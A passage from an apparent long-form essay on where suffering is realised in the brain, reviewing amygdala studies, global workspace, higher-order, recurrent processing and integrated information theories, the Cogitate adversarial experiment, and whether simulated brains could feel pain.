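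Mice can't tell us how unpleasant something is, so Corder and colleagues had to infer it from behaviour. Silencing the neurons might have removed the unpleasantness, or only the motivation to act on it. Even if it removed the unpleasantness, the neurons might only relay a signal that the rest of the brain needs to produce it. The amygdala as a whole does not seem to deal only with affect, since Meng, Yue and colleagues (2022) found that the basolateral amygdala has separate inputs for the sensory and emotional sides of pain (*Distinct basolateral amygdala excitatory inputs mediate the somatosensory and aversive-affective components*).

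The human evidence about the amygdala conflicts. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* describes H.M., a patient who lost both amygdalae and much of the surrounding tissue in an operation for epilepsy. In a later test, he did not find even the hottest stimulus painful. But Feinstein and colleagues point out that he may have had nerve damage in his limbs, which could explain the result. Roger, a patient with no amygdala on either side, rated cold water as almost maximally unpleasant. If a group of neurons in the amygdala makes pain unpleasant in mice, then either humans differ from mice or other tissue can take over that function.

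If badness occurred in the amygdala of a mouse and somewhere else in Roger, it would not be in the same place in every brain, but it might still be one kind of computation that different tissue can carry out. It would also be distributed on a small scale, because an ensemble consists of many neurons working in parallel. Locating badness in a small area would therefore support the claim that suffering happens in one place in a given brain, but not that it happens in a single cell or a single moment.

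### Why finding a signal is not finding the pain

A brain region from which researchers can decode pain may cause the pain, realise it or respond to it, and the accuracy of the decoding does not show which. Petre and colleagues' data illustrate the problem. In one analysis, the predictions of their whole-brain model explained 10 per cent of the variation in people's pain ratings, and the temperature of the probe on the skin explained another 34 per cent. The temperature therefore predicted pain better than the brain model did, but we already know that heat causes the pain rather than realising it. When a brain region carries information about pain, we usually don't know which role it plays.

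Scanners can also miss a region that matters. If the neurons that realise pain were scattered among thousands of others in the same voxel, their activity could be lost in the average. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* adds that any sudden, noticeable stimulus produces a large and widespread response, which might hide a smaller one that is specific to pain. Not finding a pain region in scans is therefore only moderate evidence that there isn't one.

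Experiments that change the brain identify causes better than scans do, but they have limits. Stimulation that produces pain may work through other regions, and studies of brain damage face Miller's Jenga problem. Combined, the methods could identify a much stronger candidate, a region where stimulation always caused pain, silencing always stopped pain at once, before the brain could reorganise, and activity followed what people felt even when that differed from the stimulus. No region of the human brain has yet met all three conditions. Even if one did, its activity might be the last necessary step before the pain and not the pain itself.

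Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for pain's location in the brain. In *A Manifesto in Defense of Pain Complexity*, Picañol Párraga and Castellanos (2023) argue that only a whole organism can be in pain, so it is a fallacy to attribute pain to a brain or a part of one. They are right that the person is the one who has the pain, but it can still be useful to locate the process, just as it is useful to know that most of a person's digestion happens in the intestine. They also argue that nerves in the body contribute to conditions such as phantom limb pain, which researchers used to blame on the brain alone. This shows that pain has causes outside the brain, but the process that realises pain could still be entirely within it.

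Hardcastle has a more promising alternative. She accepts that no region seems necessary or sufficient for pain, but denies that pain therefore has no specific basis in the brain. Because neurons in many areas handle several kinds of information at once, she suggests thinking of a pain as a changing pattern of activity, like a whirlpool in water. A whirlpool is a single process with a location, even though it doesn't depend on any particular drop. Pain might likewise be integrated and roughly located without belonging to any one region.

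To test this idea, researchers would have to record from much of the brain at once and work out which activity belongs to the pattern. Hardcastle cites recordings from about 24,000 neurons in 34 regions of rodent brains, in which signals from a noticeable stimulus spread across the whole brain in about 300 milliseconds. These were not recordings of pain, but if signals from an injury spread as fast, researchers should expect to find traces of the pain almost everywhere within a third of a second, including in regions that have no part in realising it.

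## Brain-wide broadcast or local loops

If signals from an injury reach most of the brain within a third of a second, that spread might cause the pain. Or the pain might begin in a small circuit before the signals spread, and would have occurred even if they hadn't. The main theories of consciousness differ on this, and therefore on whether one brain can have several separate experiences of suffering at once.

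### The global workspace

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) observe that most of what a brain does is unconscious. People recognise faces, parse sentences and keep their balance without being aware of how they do it. But at any moment, they can talk about a small part of the brain's information, hold it in mind, combine it with other thoughts and apply it to whatever problem they choose. Dehaene and Naccache attribute this ability to a circuit called the global neuronal workspace, which they think evolved to share information flexibly among the brain's many specialised processors. These processors work in parallel and compete for access to the workspace.

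Dehaene (2026), in the Collège de France lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, describes ignition, which happens when a content wins the competition for the workspace. Some of the workspace neurons, which lie in the prefrontal cortex and other regions that combine information from many sources, suddenly begin to fire together and send signals back to the processors. This activity sustains itself for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. Only some neurons take part, since if all of them did it would be an epileptic seizure, and which ones fire determines what the person experiences.

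Suppose the workspace had only four neurons, each in a different region. If the first, third and fourth fire, the person feels a pain in the foot, and if the second and third fire, the person hears a bang. The pain is the whole pattern rather than the firing of any one neuron. The third neuron, for example, also fires when the person hears the bang. The neurons in the pattern help keep one another active. On this theory, suffering is one integrated process with a fairly definite beginning, but it is spread across several regions.

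Dehaene's workspace admits only one content at a time, so a pain and a bang would have to enter it one after the other. The psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed an earlier version of the theory, was less strict. *The disunity of consciousness* (O'Brien and Opie, 1998) describes his view as allowing compatible contents to fuse into one experience, while conflicting ones compete. On this view, a person could not consciously hear speech in the left ear and see a glass fall on the right at the same moment. Toothache and grief might alternate or fuse, but neither version of the theory allows them to be two separate sufferings at the same time.

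If Lionel Naccache is right that access to information accounts for all of conscious experience, a signal that is never broadcast across the brain through the global workspace would not hurt at all.

### How global must a broadcast be?

Workspace theorists can cite ignition to answer Tomasik's argument that large and small broadcasts differ only in degree. Dehaene describes an experiment by Michael Cohen and colleagues (2024), who showed people faces and varied the delay before a mask appeared. The brain's early responses changed smoothly with the delay, but the response between 200 and 300 milliseconds after the face stayed small at short delays and then jumped as the delay increased. The jump also occurred when people were looking only for a rare green circle and did not have to report the faces. So there seems to be a sharp transition in the brain, at least for faces.

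However, the experiment measured how abruptly a network responds, which reveals little about how large the network has to be. A workspace connecting ten processors might ignite as abruptly as one connecting a thousand. If a surgeon could disconnect the processors from the workspace one at a time, beginning with speech, the patient would at first be unable to describe a pain but would surely still have it. Once every processor was disconnected, nothing would receive the broadcast. Dehaene says that the signals go back to all processors, but this can't be a strict requirement, because then a stroke that destroyed one processor would end all experience.

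It is also unclear whether a broadcast has to reach a certain number of neurons or a certain share of the brain, and both options have unattractive implications. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, less than a thousandth as many as a human. If the number matters, and the threshold is high enough to exclude local activity in a human brain, mice probably don't suffer. If the share matters, a network the size of a mouse's brain could suffer on its own but would stop suffering once it was part of a larger brain that didn't respond to it, even if nothing inside the network had changed.

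*Scaling up from sentience* (2025) suggests that the strength of a signal at its source may matter more than how far it travels, so a strong signal in a small region could be enough for an experience. But according to the paper, this model doesn't explain why something so local would seem to pervade a person's whole experience, as severe pain does.

### Higher-order theories

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the person has another mental state that represents it. The brain's assessment of damage to the foot would be a first-order state. It would become a conscious pain when the person also represented themselves as being in that state. The second state doesn't have to be conscious, because otherwise it would need a third state to represent it, and so on without end.

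These theories began in philosophy, without any claims about the brain. Most current versions place the second state in the prefrontal cortex. In some, the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of the experience, so what the person feels depends on what the second state represents. In others, it only makes the person conscious of content held elsewhere, such as in the visual cortex.

We can see where each version locates suffering by imagining that the second state misfires and represents a severe pain in the foot when the sensory networks have registered no damage. If the person still suffers, the second state must realise the suffering by itself, and the first state is only its usual cause. If the person does not suffer, then suffering requires both states and is spread over two regions and the link between them. The first answer makes the sensory pain strangely irrelevant to how much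 it hurts. The second implies that someone could sincerely believe they were in agony, and behave accordingly, while feeling nothing. I see no way to avoid this choice by looking at ordinary pains, because both states are present in them.

Higher-order theories allow a person to have more than one experience at a time. Two second-order states could represent two pains, or one could represent both. Under these theories, an animal that can't represent its own mental states would feel nothing, so it couldn't suffer.

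Some evidence from brain damage fits these theories. Dehaene reports a study in which 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex had to identify digits followed by a mask. They needed a longer gap between digit and mask than healthy people did to see the digit, but when they said they had seen it, they named it as accurately as anyone else. Dehaene regards this as support for the workspace, but a higher-order theorist could predict the same result. The damage also made seeing harder without preventing it, so if the prefrontal cortex is necessary for all experience, the undamaged tissue must have been enough.

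### Recurrent processing and micro-consciousness

In the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, experience requires much less of the brain. When an image reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the stages of the visual cortex. Lamme argues that this sweep is unconscious however far it goes, and that experience begins when the later stages send signals back to the earlier ones and the two continue to influence each other. Such a loop can form entirely within the back of the brain.

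The main evidence comes from masking. A mask that follows an image closely leaves the forward sweep largely intact but disrupts later processing, and people report that they saw nothing. Distraction, by contrast, seems to leave the processing of complex visual features relatively intact, probably because local feedback survives. Lamme would say that a distracted person may experience an image without being able to report it. A workspace theorist would say that the feedback prepared the image for consciousness but the image never ignited. The experiments don't show which description is right, because they rely on reports to find out what people experienced.

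Lamme developed his theory to explain vision. If it also applies to pain, the relevant loops might lie within the insula or between the insula and neighbouring regions. Several loops could run at once, and a person could feel pain from a tack while attending to something else.

The neurobiologist Semir Zeki divides experience more finely. Different regions of the visual cortex specialise in colour, motion and other attributes, and damage to one region can remove the perception of one attribute. O'Brien and Opie retell his case of a woman who could no longer see movement after a lesion outside the primary visual area. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, and she couldn't tell when the cup was full. She could still perceive movement by sound and touch, and her vision seemed otherwise normal.

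Zeki's other main evidence is about timing. In 1997 he and Konstantinos Moutoussis showed people squares that switched between red and green while alternating between upward and downward movement, and asked them which colour went with which direction. The answers implied that people perceived a change of colour roughly 70 to 80 milliseconds before a simultaneous change of direction. Zeki concluded that the regions for colour and motion each produce their own small experience, or micro-consciousness, when they finish processing.

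This would be puzzling if a whole scene became conscious in a single ignition. But colour might reach the workspace first, or people might experience both changes together and pair them wrongly afterwards. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that the order in which people judge that things happened need not be the order in which they experienced them.

O'Brien and Opie apply a similar idea to all experience. They compare consciousness to a multi-track recording, in which each instrument has its own track and an engineer can remove one without affecting the rest. Someone on a country walk sees the path, hears birds and feels their feet on the ground at the same time. O'Brien and Opie think that many mechanisms across the cortex each produce one of these elements, and that no central system has to collect them. In later work they identified each element with a stable pattern of activity, one that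 a neural network settles into and holds for a while.

Their best evidence concerns people recovering from damage to the primary visual cortex. At first these people see pure motion, without shape or colour. Then they see a uniform brightness across the whole visual field. Colours return next, as patches separate from any object, and only later attach to the right objects. If one mechanism had to combine these attributes before anyone could experience them, these people should not see colours separate from objects.

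This is a good objection to Baars, who held that the workspace admits only contents that fit together. It's weaker against a workspace that broadcasts whatever wins the competition, including an isolated patch of colour. The case of the woman who lost her sense of visual motion doesn't settle the question, since a damaged region would have no information about motion to send to a workspace. O'Brien and Opie concede that a defender could say this, but reply that their account is simpler because it needs no mechanism beyond those that process colour and motion.

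The burning quality, location and unpleasantness of a pain might be separate elements, each with its own network. Suffering would then be only the unpleasantness. Toothache and grief could both feel bad at once without competing for a single channel. Pain asymbolia would be the counterpart of motion blindness, with unpleasantness missing instead of motion, though the evidence that asymbolia works this way is weak.

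### How separate elements could make one experience

If the heat of a burn and its unpleasantness are separate elements of experience, it is not obvious why the unpleasantness seems to belong to the burn. O'Brien and Opie answer that the elements cohere, just as we feel our feet where we see them and hear a voice from the direction of the speaker. They add that our sense of being a single subject may come from the story we constantly tell ourselves or from the point of view that our senses share. This sense is one more part of experience, so it doesn't make the rest a single thing.

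However, coherence can't be enough to make several experiences into one. Two friends watching the same kettle have experiences that agree very well, but those experiences are still separate. Adding a sense of being one subject doesn't help much, because a brain could represent all of its experiences as belonging to one person and be wrong. We would still need to know what makes that representation correct.

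*Scaling up from sentience* compares the brain to a skeleton, whose structure limits how a body can move before any muscle contracts. Natural selection could similarly have adjusted the strengths of the elements over many generations so that they add up to a useful whole, without any process having to combine them in real time. This might explain why a worse burn is usually more unpleasant, but not why the same subject feels both the heat and the unpleasantness.

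The most plausible remedy is for the elements to affect one another. In recordings, the insula and the amygdala became synchronised within a second of a painful stimulus, which suggests that the networks for pain do interact. But the more strongly a burn's unpleasantness, heat and location depend on one another, the less reason there is to count three experiences instead of one. A theory of local elements would then become a theory of a single process that does not need the prefrontal cortex. It would still differ from workspace theory about what a distracted person feels.

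### The Cogitate experiment

Researchers used to test these theories mostly with methods they chose themselves. According to Mudrik (2025), one review of the field found that the theory an experiment would support could be predicted from its methods alone, whatever the result. The Cogitate project tried to avoid this through an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment and on what would count as failure before anyone collects the data. The rivals were workspace theory and integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way a network's parts influence one another and predicts that it occurs mainly at the back of the cortex.

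Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Of the 256 participants, 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Researchers who supported neither theory collected and analysed the data.

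The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image lasted 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and faced left, right or forwards. In each block of trials, participants had to spot two particular targets, such as one face and one object. When the targets were a face and an object, the letters were irrelevant to the task but still visible. This helped to separate brain activity related to seeing from activity related to doing the task.

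| | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The prefrontal cortex carries it | The back of the cortex carries it best, and prefrontal data add nothing | Both regions carried category, but only the back clearly carried orientation. Prefrontal data added nothing |
| When | A brief burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Activity for as long as the image lasts | A prefrontal burst at the start but none at the end. Some activity at the back lasted, but orientation faded after 0.5 seconds |
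| Which regions synchronise | Category areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Category areas with early visual cortex, throughout | Neither, on the agreed measure. Another measure found brief links with both |

In the patients with electrodes, a decoding program distinguished faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex, and about 70 per cent using activity in the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The prefrontal information was stable for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, however long the image stayed on the screen. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed the predicted pair of bursts. At the back of the cortex, only 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long the image lasted.

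Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing second burst the most serious problem for workspace theory. When an image gives way to a blank screen, what people see obviously changes, and the same methods did detect responses in the visual cortex to that change. For integrated information theory, the most serious problem is the lack of lasting synchrony.

The experiment didn't find orientation in the prefrontal cortex, which also counts against higher-order theories in which that region supplies the content of experience, but not against those in which it only makes people conscious of content elsewhere. The results fit recurrent processing theory fairly well, since it also predicts visual content at the back of the brain. But people presumably saw a face's orientation for the whole 1.5 seconds, so any theory that equates seeing with lasting activity there has to explain why the orientation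 signal faded.

### Replies and later tests

Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results confirmed their main claim, that the back of the cortex is sufficient for experience. They blamed the missing synchrony partly on the electrodes, only 12 of which were in early visual cortex, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. That is a reasonable excuse for one failed prediction, but activity at the back of the cortex only weakly supports their theory in particular, because, as Dehaene points out, visual neurons respond to images even under general anaesthesia.

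In defense of the workspace theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* stresses that the burst at the start occurred in the predicted period, even for irrelevant images and whatever their duration. It also objects that every image was clearly visible, so the experiment could not compare conscious with unconscious processing. Dehaene adds that the recordings were too coarse to detect orientation in the prefrontal cortex. In monkeys, individual prefrontal neurons do follow the direction of movement the animal perceives, even when it doesn't have to report anything.

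Dehaene's suggested explanation for the missing second burst is more surprising. He thinks people may have been aware of each image only briefly, then thought about something else and never noticed it disappear. Under the protocol, the second burst would occur only if people consciously detected the disappearance. But the agreed criteria counted its absence as a challenge to the theory, and the experiment assumed that people saw the images throughout. The theory becomes hard to refute if any missing burst can be explained as a lack of awareness.

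Dehaene reports a follow-up experiment by Lepauvre, Engeser, Melloni and himself (2026) that tested this explanation separately. *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period* notes that earlier studies had not directly measured when conscious access occurs. In the experiment, people saw Cogitate's images and also had to make a decision about a sound. If an image occupies the workspace, the response to the sound should be late. The appearance of an image considerably delayed the response, even when the image was not a target and needed no response itself. The image's disappearance had only a very small effect, which may have been due to expectation.

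This supports the claim that an image briefly occupies a central stage of processing. It doesn't show that people stopped seeing the image afterwards, because the bottleneck may limit decisions without limiting experience. Claire Sergent argues that conscious access can occur some time after a stimulus, which makes Dehaene's reading possible but doesn't establish it.

Workspace theorists no longer treat the P3b, a large electrical wave that appears more than 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, as a signature of consciousness. Dehaene now accepts that it often vanishes when people see something but don't have to report it. A reanalysis that Hutchinson and colleagues submitted for publication in 2026 found a different sign of awareness. From about 200 milliseconds onwards, a steady pattern of brain activity appeared whenever people were aware of a picture, with or without a report. Further tests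 are under way in animals, where denser recordings are possible. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on mice and non-human primates.

Dehaene's reply has a consequence for long-lasting pain. Under the original prediction, an experience could continue between bursts while the brain stored its content without detectable activity. A steady toothache would then hurt even when nothing was being broadcast, so broadcasting could not be what realises the pain. If the experience lasts only as long as the burst, a steady toothache consists of brief, separate episodes of pain. For example, if it ignited the workspace for 200 milliseconds every two seconds, an hour of toothache would contain six minutes of pain.

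### Does pain work like vision?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns vision. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch recommended vision as a convenient form of consciousness to study, reasoning that seeing, thinking and pain probably depend on "rather similar mechanisms". The neuroscientist Biyu He doubts this assumption in *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness*. She notes that pain research has had little influence on the theories, even though pain is by definition a form of consciousness.

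Her argument begins with differences within vision itself. In one study, researchers could decode what people saw from activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex when a figure was ambiguous, but not when it was clear. People also take about 300 milliseconds to recognise a clear picture, but about 800 to recognise a degraded one they have learned to make out. If where and when the brain produces a visual experience depends on the picture, it would be rash to use experiments with faces to predict where and when it produces the pain of a burn.

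Cogitate's results also don't show where badness arises, because seeing a picture of a face needn't feel good or bad. *Scaling up from sentience* cites work by Berridge and Kringelbach that attributes pleasure to small centres beneath the cortex. If displeasure has similar sources, it may arise in neither the prefrontal cortex nor the back of the cortex. On the other hand, the woman who no longer minded her agonising pain had undergone a lobotomy, which cuts connections of the prefrontal cortex. Though hers is a single case, it suggests that this region may matter more for suffering than for seeing a face.

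A workspace theorist can reply that the theory is meant to apply to any content. On this view, whatever circuits assess damage or produce displeasure, the person suffers only when the result reaches the workspace. The bottleneck in decisions does affect sights and sounds alike, and demanding tasks do reduce pain. But this reply defends only the general idea of a broadcast. It doesn't establish whether the details found in vision, such as how long an ignition lasts, also apply to suffering.

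Researchers could test those details by adapting Cogitate to pain. They could apply painful heat for different lengths of time while people attended to something else, and check whether the prefrontal cortex responded only when the heat began or for as long as it lasted. They could also measure how long the heat delayed decisions about sounds. A brief prefrontal burst during pain that people rated as constant would be hard to reconcile with workspace theory, because it is much less plausible that someone stopped noticing a burn than a letter on a screen. The hard part would be keeping people's attention elsewhere, since pain attracts it unusually strongly.

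## Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has been developing since 2004, has an exact rule for determining which neurons belong to the subject in pain and which only send that subject signals. Workspace theory and recurrent processing theory leave this boundary vague. Researchers who found the brain activity that accompanies pain, whether a brain-wide burst or a local loop, would still have to work out where the boundary lies.

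IIT starts from experience and works back to the brain. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for its subject, it is specific, it is one whole, it has definite borders, and it has a structure of parts and relations. They then look for physical systems with matching properties. In IIT, to exist physically is to be able to affect things and be affected by them. A system that exists for itself must therefore have causal power over itself, and a system that is one whole must have causal power that its parts would lack if separated.

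### How the theory finds a subject

The calculation requires the probability of each possible next state of a set of units, such as neurons, given each possible present state. It has four steps:

1. Find the next state and the previous state that the set's present state singles out most strongly.
2. Divide the set into parts, replace the signals between them with random noise, and measure how much causal power over those two states is lost.
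3. Try every way of dividing the set, and keep the result for the division that makes the least difference, with an allowance for how many connections each division could sever. This measures how far the whole exceeds its parts.
4. Calculate a score for every other set of units in the same way. Wherever sets overlap, only the one with the highest score is a subject, and the others have no experience of their own.

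The score is the set's integrated information, written φ (phi). Step 4 is called the exclusion rule, and a set that wins at this step is called a complex. The theory also applies this rule to units and time steps, so it uses neurons or groups of neurons, and milliseconds or seconds, depending on which combination gives the highest φ.

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, revised the definition of φ. It now depends on three quantities for the next state:

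p log₂(p/q),  p log₂(p/r),  log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability of the singled-out next state given the present one, q is its probability after the cut, and r is its average probability over all possible present states. The previous state has three matching quantities, and φ is the smallest of the six. A set S is a subject if φ(S) > φ(T) for every other set T that shares at least one unit with S.

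The system's present state must make one next state much more likely than chance, and much more likely than the separated parts would make it, while leaving other next states possible. The last condition is new. Mayner and colleagues reason that a system with only one possible next state makes no difference to itself by entering that state.

In the three-unit network from the discussion of serial computers, A and B swap values at every tick, and C comes on if either of them was on. Suppose each copy now succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. The probability that A and B both get the right value is p = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With both links cut, each value is equally likely to be on or off, so q = 0.25, and r is also 0.25. The first two quantities are both 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.25), or 1.37, and the third is log₂(1/0.81), or 0.30. The figures for the previous state are the same, so φ = 0.30.

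A and B each score zero alone, because neither influences its own next value, and any set that includes C scores zero because C influences nothing. So A and B together form a minimal subject. If they copied each other perfectly, as in the original network, p would be 1, the third quantity would be zero, and there would be no subject. Under the 2022 definition, which lacks that quantity, the same pair would score 2, so a technical revision to the theory has changed whether a system counts as having any experience.

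An invented example with a larger system shows how the exclusion rule works. A brain is made of two halves. The whole scores 7, each half scores 5, and no other set scores more than 4. The whole scores higher than either half, so it is the only subject, and neither half has an experience. If the links between the halves weaken until the whole scores 3 while each half still scores 5, both halves become subjects, because they don't overlap, and the whole is no longer one. If each half has a painful experience, there are now two sufferers instead of one. Even if the links weaken gradually, the change happens suddenly, when the score of the whole drops below 5.

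A subset of units can also score higher than the whole network and form a complex without the remaining units. In one six-unit network from the published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the whole scores 0.15, but four of its units together score 0.27. Those four form one complex, and the other two form a second with a low score.

### One subject, many neurons

The idea that suffering is a single computation can involve four claims. IIT clearly supports only the claim that suffering is one integrated process, though "process" is not quite the right word. A complex may contain a vast number of neurons, so suffering doesn't happen at a point. But the complex has a definite border, and each neuron is either inside or outside it. An experience also has a definite duration. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) uses "an experience" to mean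 the shortest moment of experience, so an hour of toothache would be a long series of painful experiences.

The theory identifies an experience, such as suffering, with the whole pattern of causes and effects among the units of a complex and among its subsets, rather than with a computation. Tononi's group calls this pattern a Φ-structure. Its total integrated information, written Φ (capital phi), is supposed to measure how much experience there is, whereas φ determines which sets of units have any.

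No part of a complex has an experience of its own, so a network that assesses damage would contribute to the pain, if it belongs to the complex, without feeling anything separately. Matter outside the complex belongs to other complexes, most of them so small that they would have almost no experience. The firing of nerve endings in an injured foot would therefore be no part of the person's suffering, contrary to the version of Tomasik's curve that never reaches zero.

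Silent neurons can contribute, however. The published paper describes a five-unit network in which Φ is 22.26. Switching one unit off lowers Φ somewhat. But if that unit is disabled, so that it stays off whatever the others do, the complex shrinks to four units and Φ falls to 3.35, even though the activity is the same as when the unit is merely off. By the same reasoning, a drug that disabled silent neurons in a person's complex could change their pain without changing their brain activity. Maudlin meant his argument about idle machinery to make this kind of consequence look absurd, but Tononi's group accepts it.

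It may also be testable. In their review *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) describe INTREPID, a project that aims to find out whether disabling neurons that are already inactive changes what people experience. They caution that an experiment can only approximate this comparison, because resting neurons always fire a little.

### What the theory offers on pain

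IIT has a much more developed account of where a pain seems to be than of why it feels bad. Grasso and colleagues attribute the feeling that space is extended to grids of neurons, in which groups of neighbouring neurons overlap much as regions of space do. They think this applies to the visual field and plausibly to the body. They conjecture that the painfulness of a prick, like the redness of red, comes from small clusters of tightly connected units. People can't break painfulness into parts by introspection, so researchers would have to work out its structure from the neurons.

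In their account, the feeling of a bee sting may combine a burning quality, a place on the body, a duration, a negative valence (unpleasantness) and an urge to withdraw. They do not explain what kind of structure makes valence negative, and call this part of the theory a proof of concept. Johnson's hypothesis that symmetry determines how pleasant an experience is could fill this gap if correct, but it isn't part of IIT.

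Albantakis and colleagues do not count affect among the essential properties of experience, because we can conceive of an experience without any mood. A system with a high Φ therefore need not suffer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed to an extreme case, a grid of inactive logic gates whose Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger. Barrett and colleagues reply that, if IIT is correct, the grid would experience only an empty, unchanging space. A large enough grid could then have a higher Φ than a person with a migraine and still not suffer. Barrett and colleagues also list the capacity for suffering among the important features of consciousness that IIT has not addressed, and they doubt that the theory's measures could capture it.

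The theory's predictions about the brain add to the difficulty. Tononi's group places the main complex mostly at the back of the cortex because neurons there form a dense lattice. They exclude the cerebellum because it is divided into modules, even though it has several times more neurons than the cortex. The back of the cortex could plausibly account for where a pain is felt, but weak evidence links its unpleasantness to the amygdala, the cingulate cortex or the prefrontal cortex. If any of these regions realises unpleasantness, the complex must extend further than the theory's supporters expect. Otherwise, these regions only cause unpleasantness that neurons elsewhere realise.

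### Why a simulated brain would not feel the pain

If IIT is right, an ordinary computer simulating a brain in agony would not be in agony. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that this holds even for a flawless simulation, because IIT's calculation applies to the physical machine, not the program. Simulated neurons affect one another only through memory and a processor, whose physical connections are nothing like a brain's. Loading a different program doesn't change those connections. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), the computer would probably divide into many parts with negligible causal structure, whatever software it runs.

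The published version of IIT 4.0 illustrates the point with three circuits for a toll booth, each of which counts eight coins before opening the gate. All three go through an equivalent sequence of eight internal states, but their units are connected differently. One circuit forms a complex with a Φ of 21.01, and another forms one with a Φ of 3.64. The third splits into three tiny complexes, because one of its units affects the other two but they do not affect it. These results are from the older version of the theory. Under the 2025 definition, all three circuits would have a φ of zero because they never make errors. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a similar result, in which a toy model of a standard computer simulated a simple integrated system but had a fundamentally different causal structure from it.

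According to IIT, an artificial brain would be conscious if its parts affected one another as neurons do. A person's pain could therefore survive the first round of Chalmers's replacement experiment, in which a chip replaces each neuron, provided that the chips preserve the neurons' causal links. In the second round, a single fast processor takes over the work of all the chips. IIT implies that the pain would then disappear or break up into fragments, while the person went on complaining about it in exactly the same words. Functionalists will see this as a reason to reject IIT. Its supporters reply that consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does. Carrying out the experiment would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect the same complaints.

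### The unfolding argument

*The unfolding argument*, a 2019 paper, bases a well-known objection to IIT on this gap between behaviour and experience. For any run of limited length, we can replace the loops in a recurrent network with a chain of layers, one for each time step, that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. Signals in the chain travel only forwards, so its φ is zero, and IIT implies that it experiences nothing.

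But researchers learn about experience from what people say and do, and the chain would produce the same reports and behavior. The objection is that IIT is false if the chain's reports are good evidence of experience, and that if they aren't, a brain's reports aren't either, so no experiment could support IIT. Recurrent processing theory faces the same problem because it also makes experience depend on feedback.

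*On the utility of toy models* answers that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, and that a substitute system's reports would have no comparable support. This seems a good reply for human brains. A person's cry of pain can be evidence of pain even though a recording of it is not. So researchers can test IIT's predictions on people, all of whom have recurrent brains. But the reply gives them no way to test the theory's implications for unfolded networks or digital computers, and these implications remain extrapolations from the human case.

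### Can anyone calculate φ for a brain?

Nobody has calculated φ for a brain, and a full calculation would take too many steps to be feasible. A complex of n units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, one for each subset of its units, and every combination of distinctions may form a relation. Six units can have up to 63 distinctions and about 9 × 10¹⁸ relations. Tononi's group hopes to find approximations and upper and lower bounds on the result.

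Barrett and colleagues argue that φ cannot yet even be approximated for a brain, because it is not well defined for one. The formula requires the probability of the next state given only the present one, but at the scales researchers normally use to model a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones. The formula also requires a fixed list of separate states, whereas a neuron's voltage varies continuously. Barrett and colleagues suggest rebuilding the calculation so that it uses only the present state, though they admit this would be a major change to the theory.

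Meanwhile, researchers rely on substitutes, the most successful of which is the perturbational complexity index. To measure it, they stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record its electrical response from the scalp. In conscious people, the response spreads widely and differs from one electrode to another. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it stays near the stimulated site and varies less. The index already helps doctors assess patients with brain injuries, and it supports the idea that consciousness requires integration.

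However, Barrett and colleagues point out that other theories, including workspace theory, can arguably explain the same results, and that the Cogitate experiment did not measure integrated information. The index also does not help find the border of a subject, because that requires comparing overlapping sets of neurons, and the index gives a single score for the whole brain's response.

### Is the exclusion rule justified?

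Suppose that both halves of the imaginary brain, whose whole scores 3 and whose halves each score 5, are in pain. If someone strengthens the links between the halves until the whole scores 6, the exclusion rule has the odd consequence that a single new subject replaces the original two, even if every neuron in the left half behaves exactly as before. The strengthened links might not even have to carry a signal, because IIT takes account of what units would do in other circumstances.

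The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019 that such cases contradict the theory's own claim that experience is intrinsic. Barrett and colleagues reply that "intrinsic" need only mean that an experience doesn't depend on an outside observer's point of view, and that matter outside a system can still affect it. This removes the contradiction, but the result is still odd because events outside the brain ordinarily affect a pain by changing something in the brain, whereas the strengthened links would end the left half's experience without changing anything in the left half.

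It is also doubtful that the rule follows from the nature of experience. Albantakis and colleagues base it partly on experiences having definite contents. Someone in a bedroom sees the whole scene in front of them, not just its left side, and doesn't see the wall behind them. But their experience would seem just as definite if a smaller part of their brain had another experience that they couldn't detect.

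To rule this out, Albantakis and colleagues add the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body* explains that, under the theory, a system below the maximum exists at best from the perspective of some other conscious being. Introspection can't support this strong metaphysical claim. Barrett and colleagues accept exclusion as a reasonable assumption, but say it is arguably the theory's only axiom that is not obvious from introspection.

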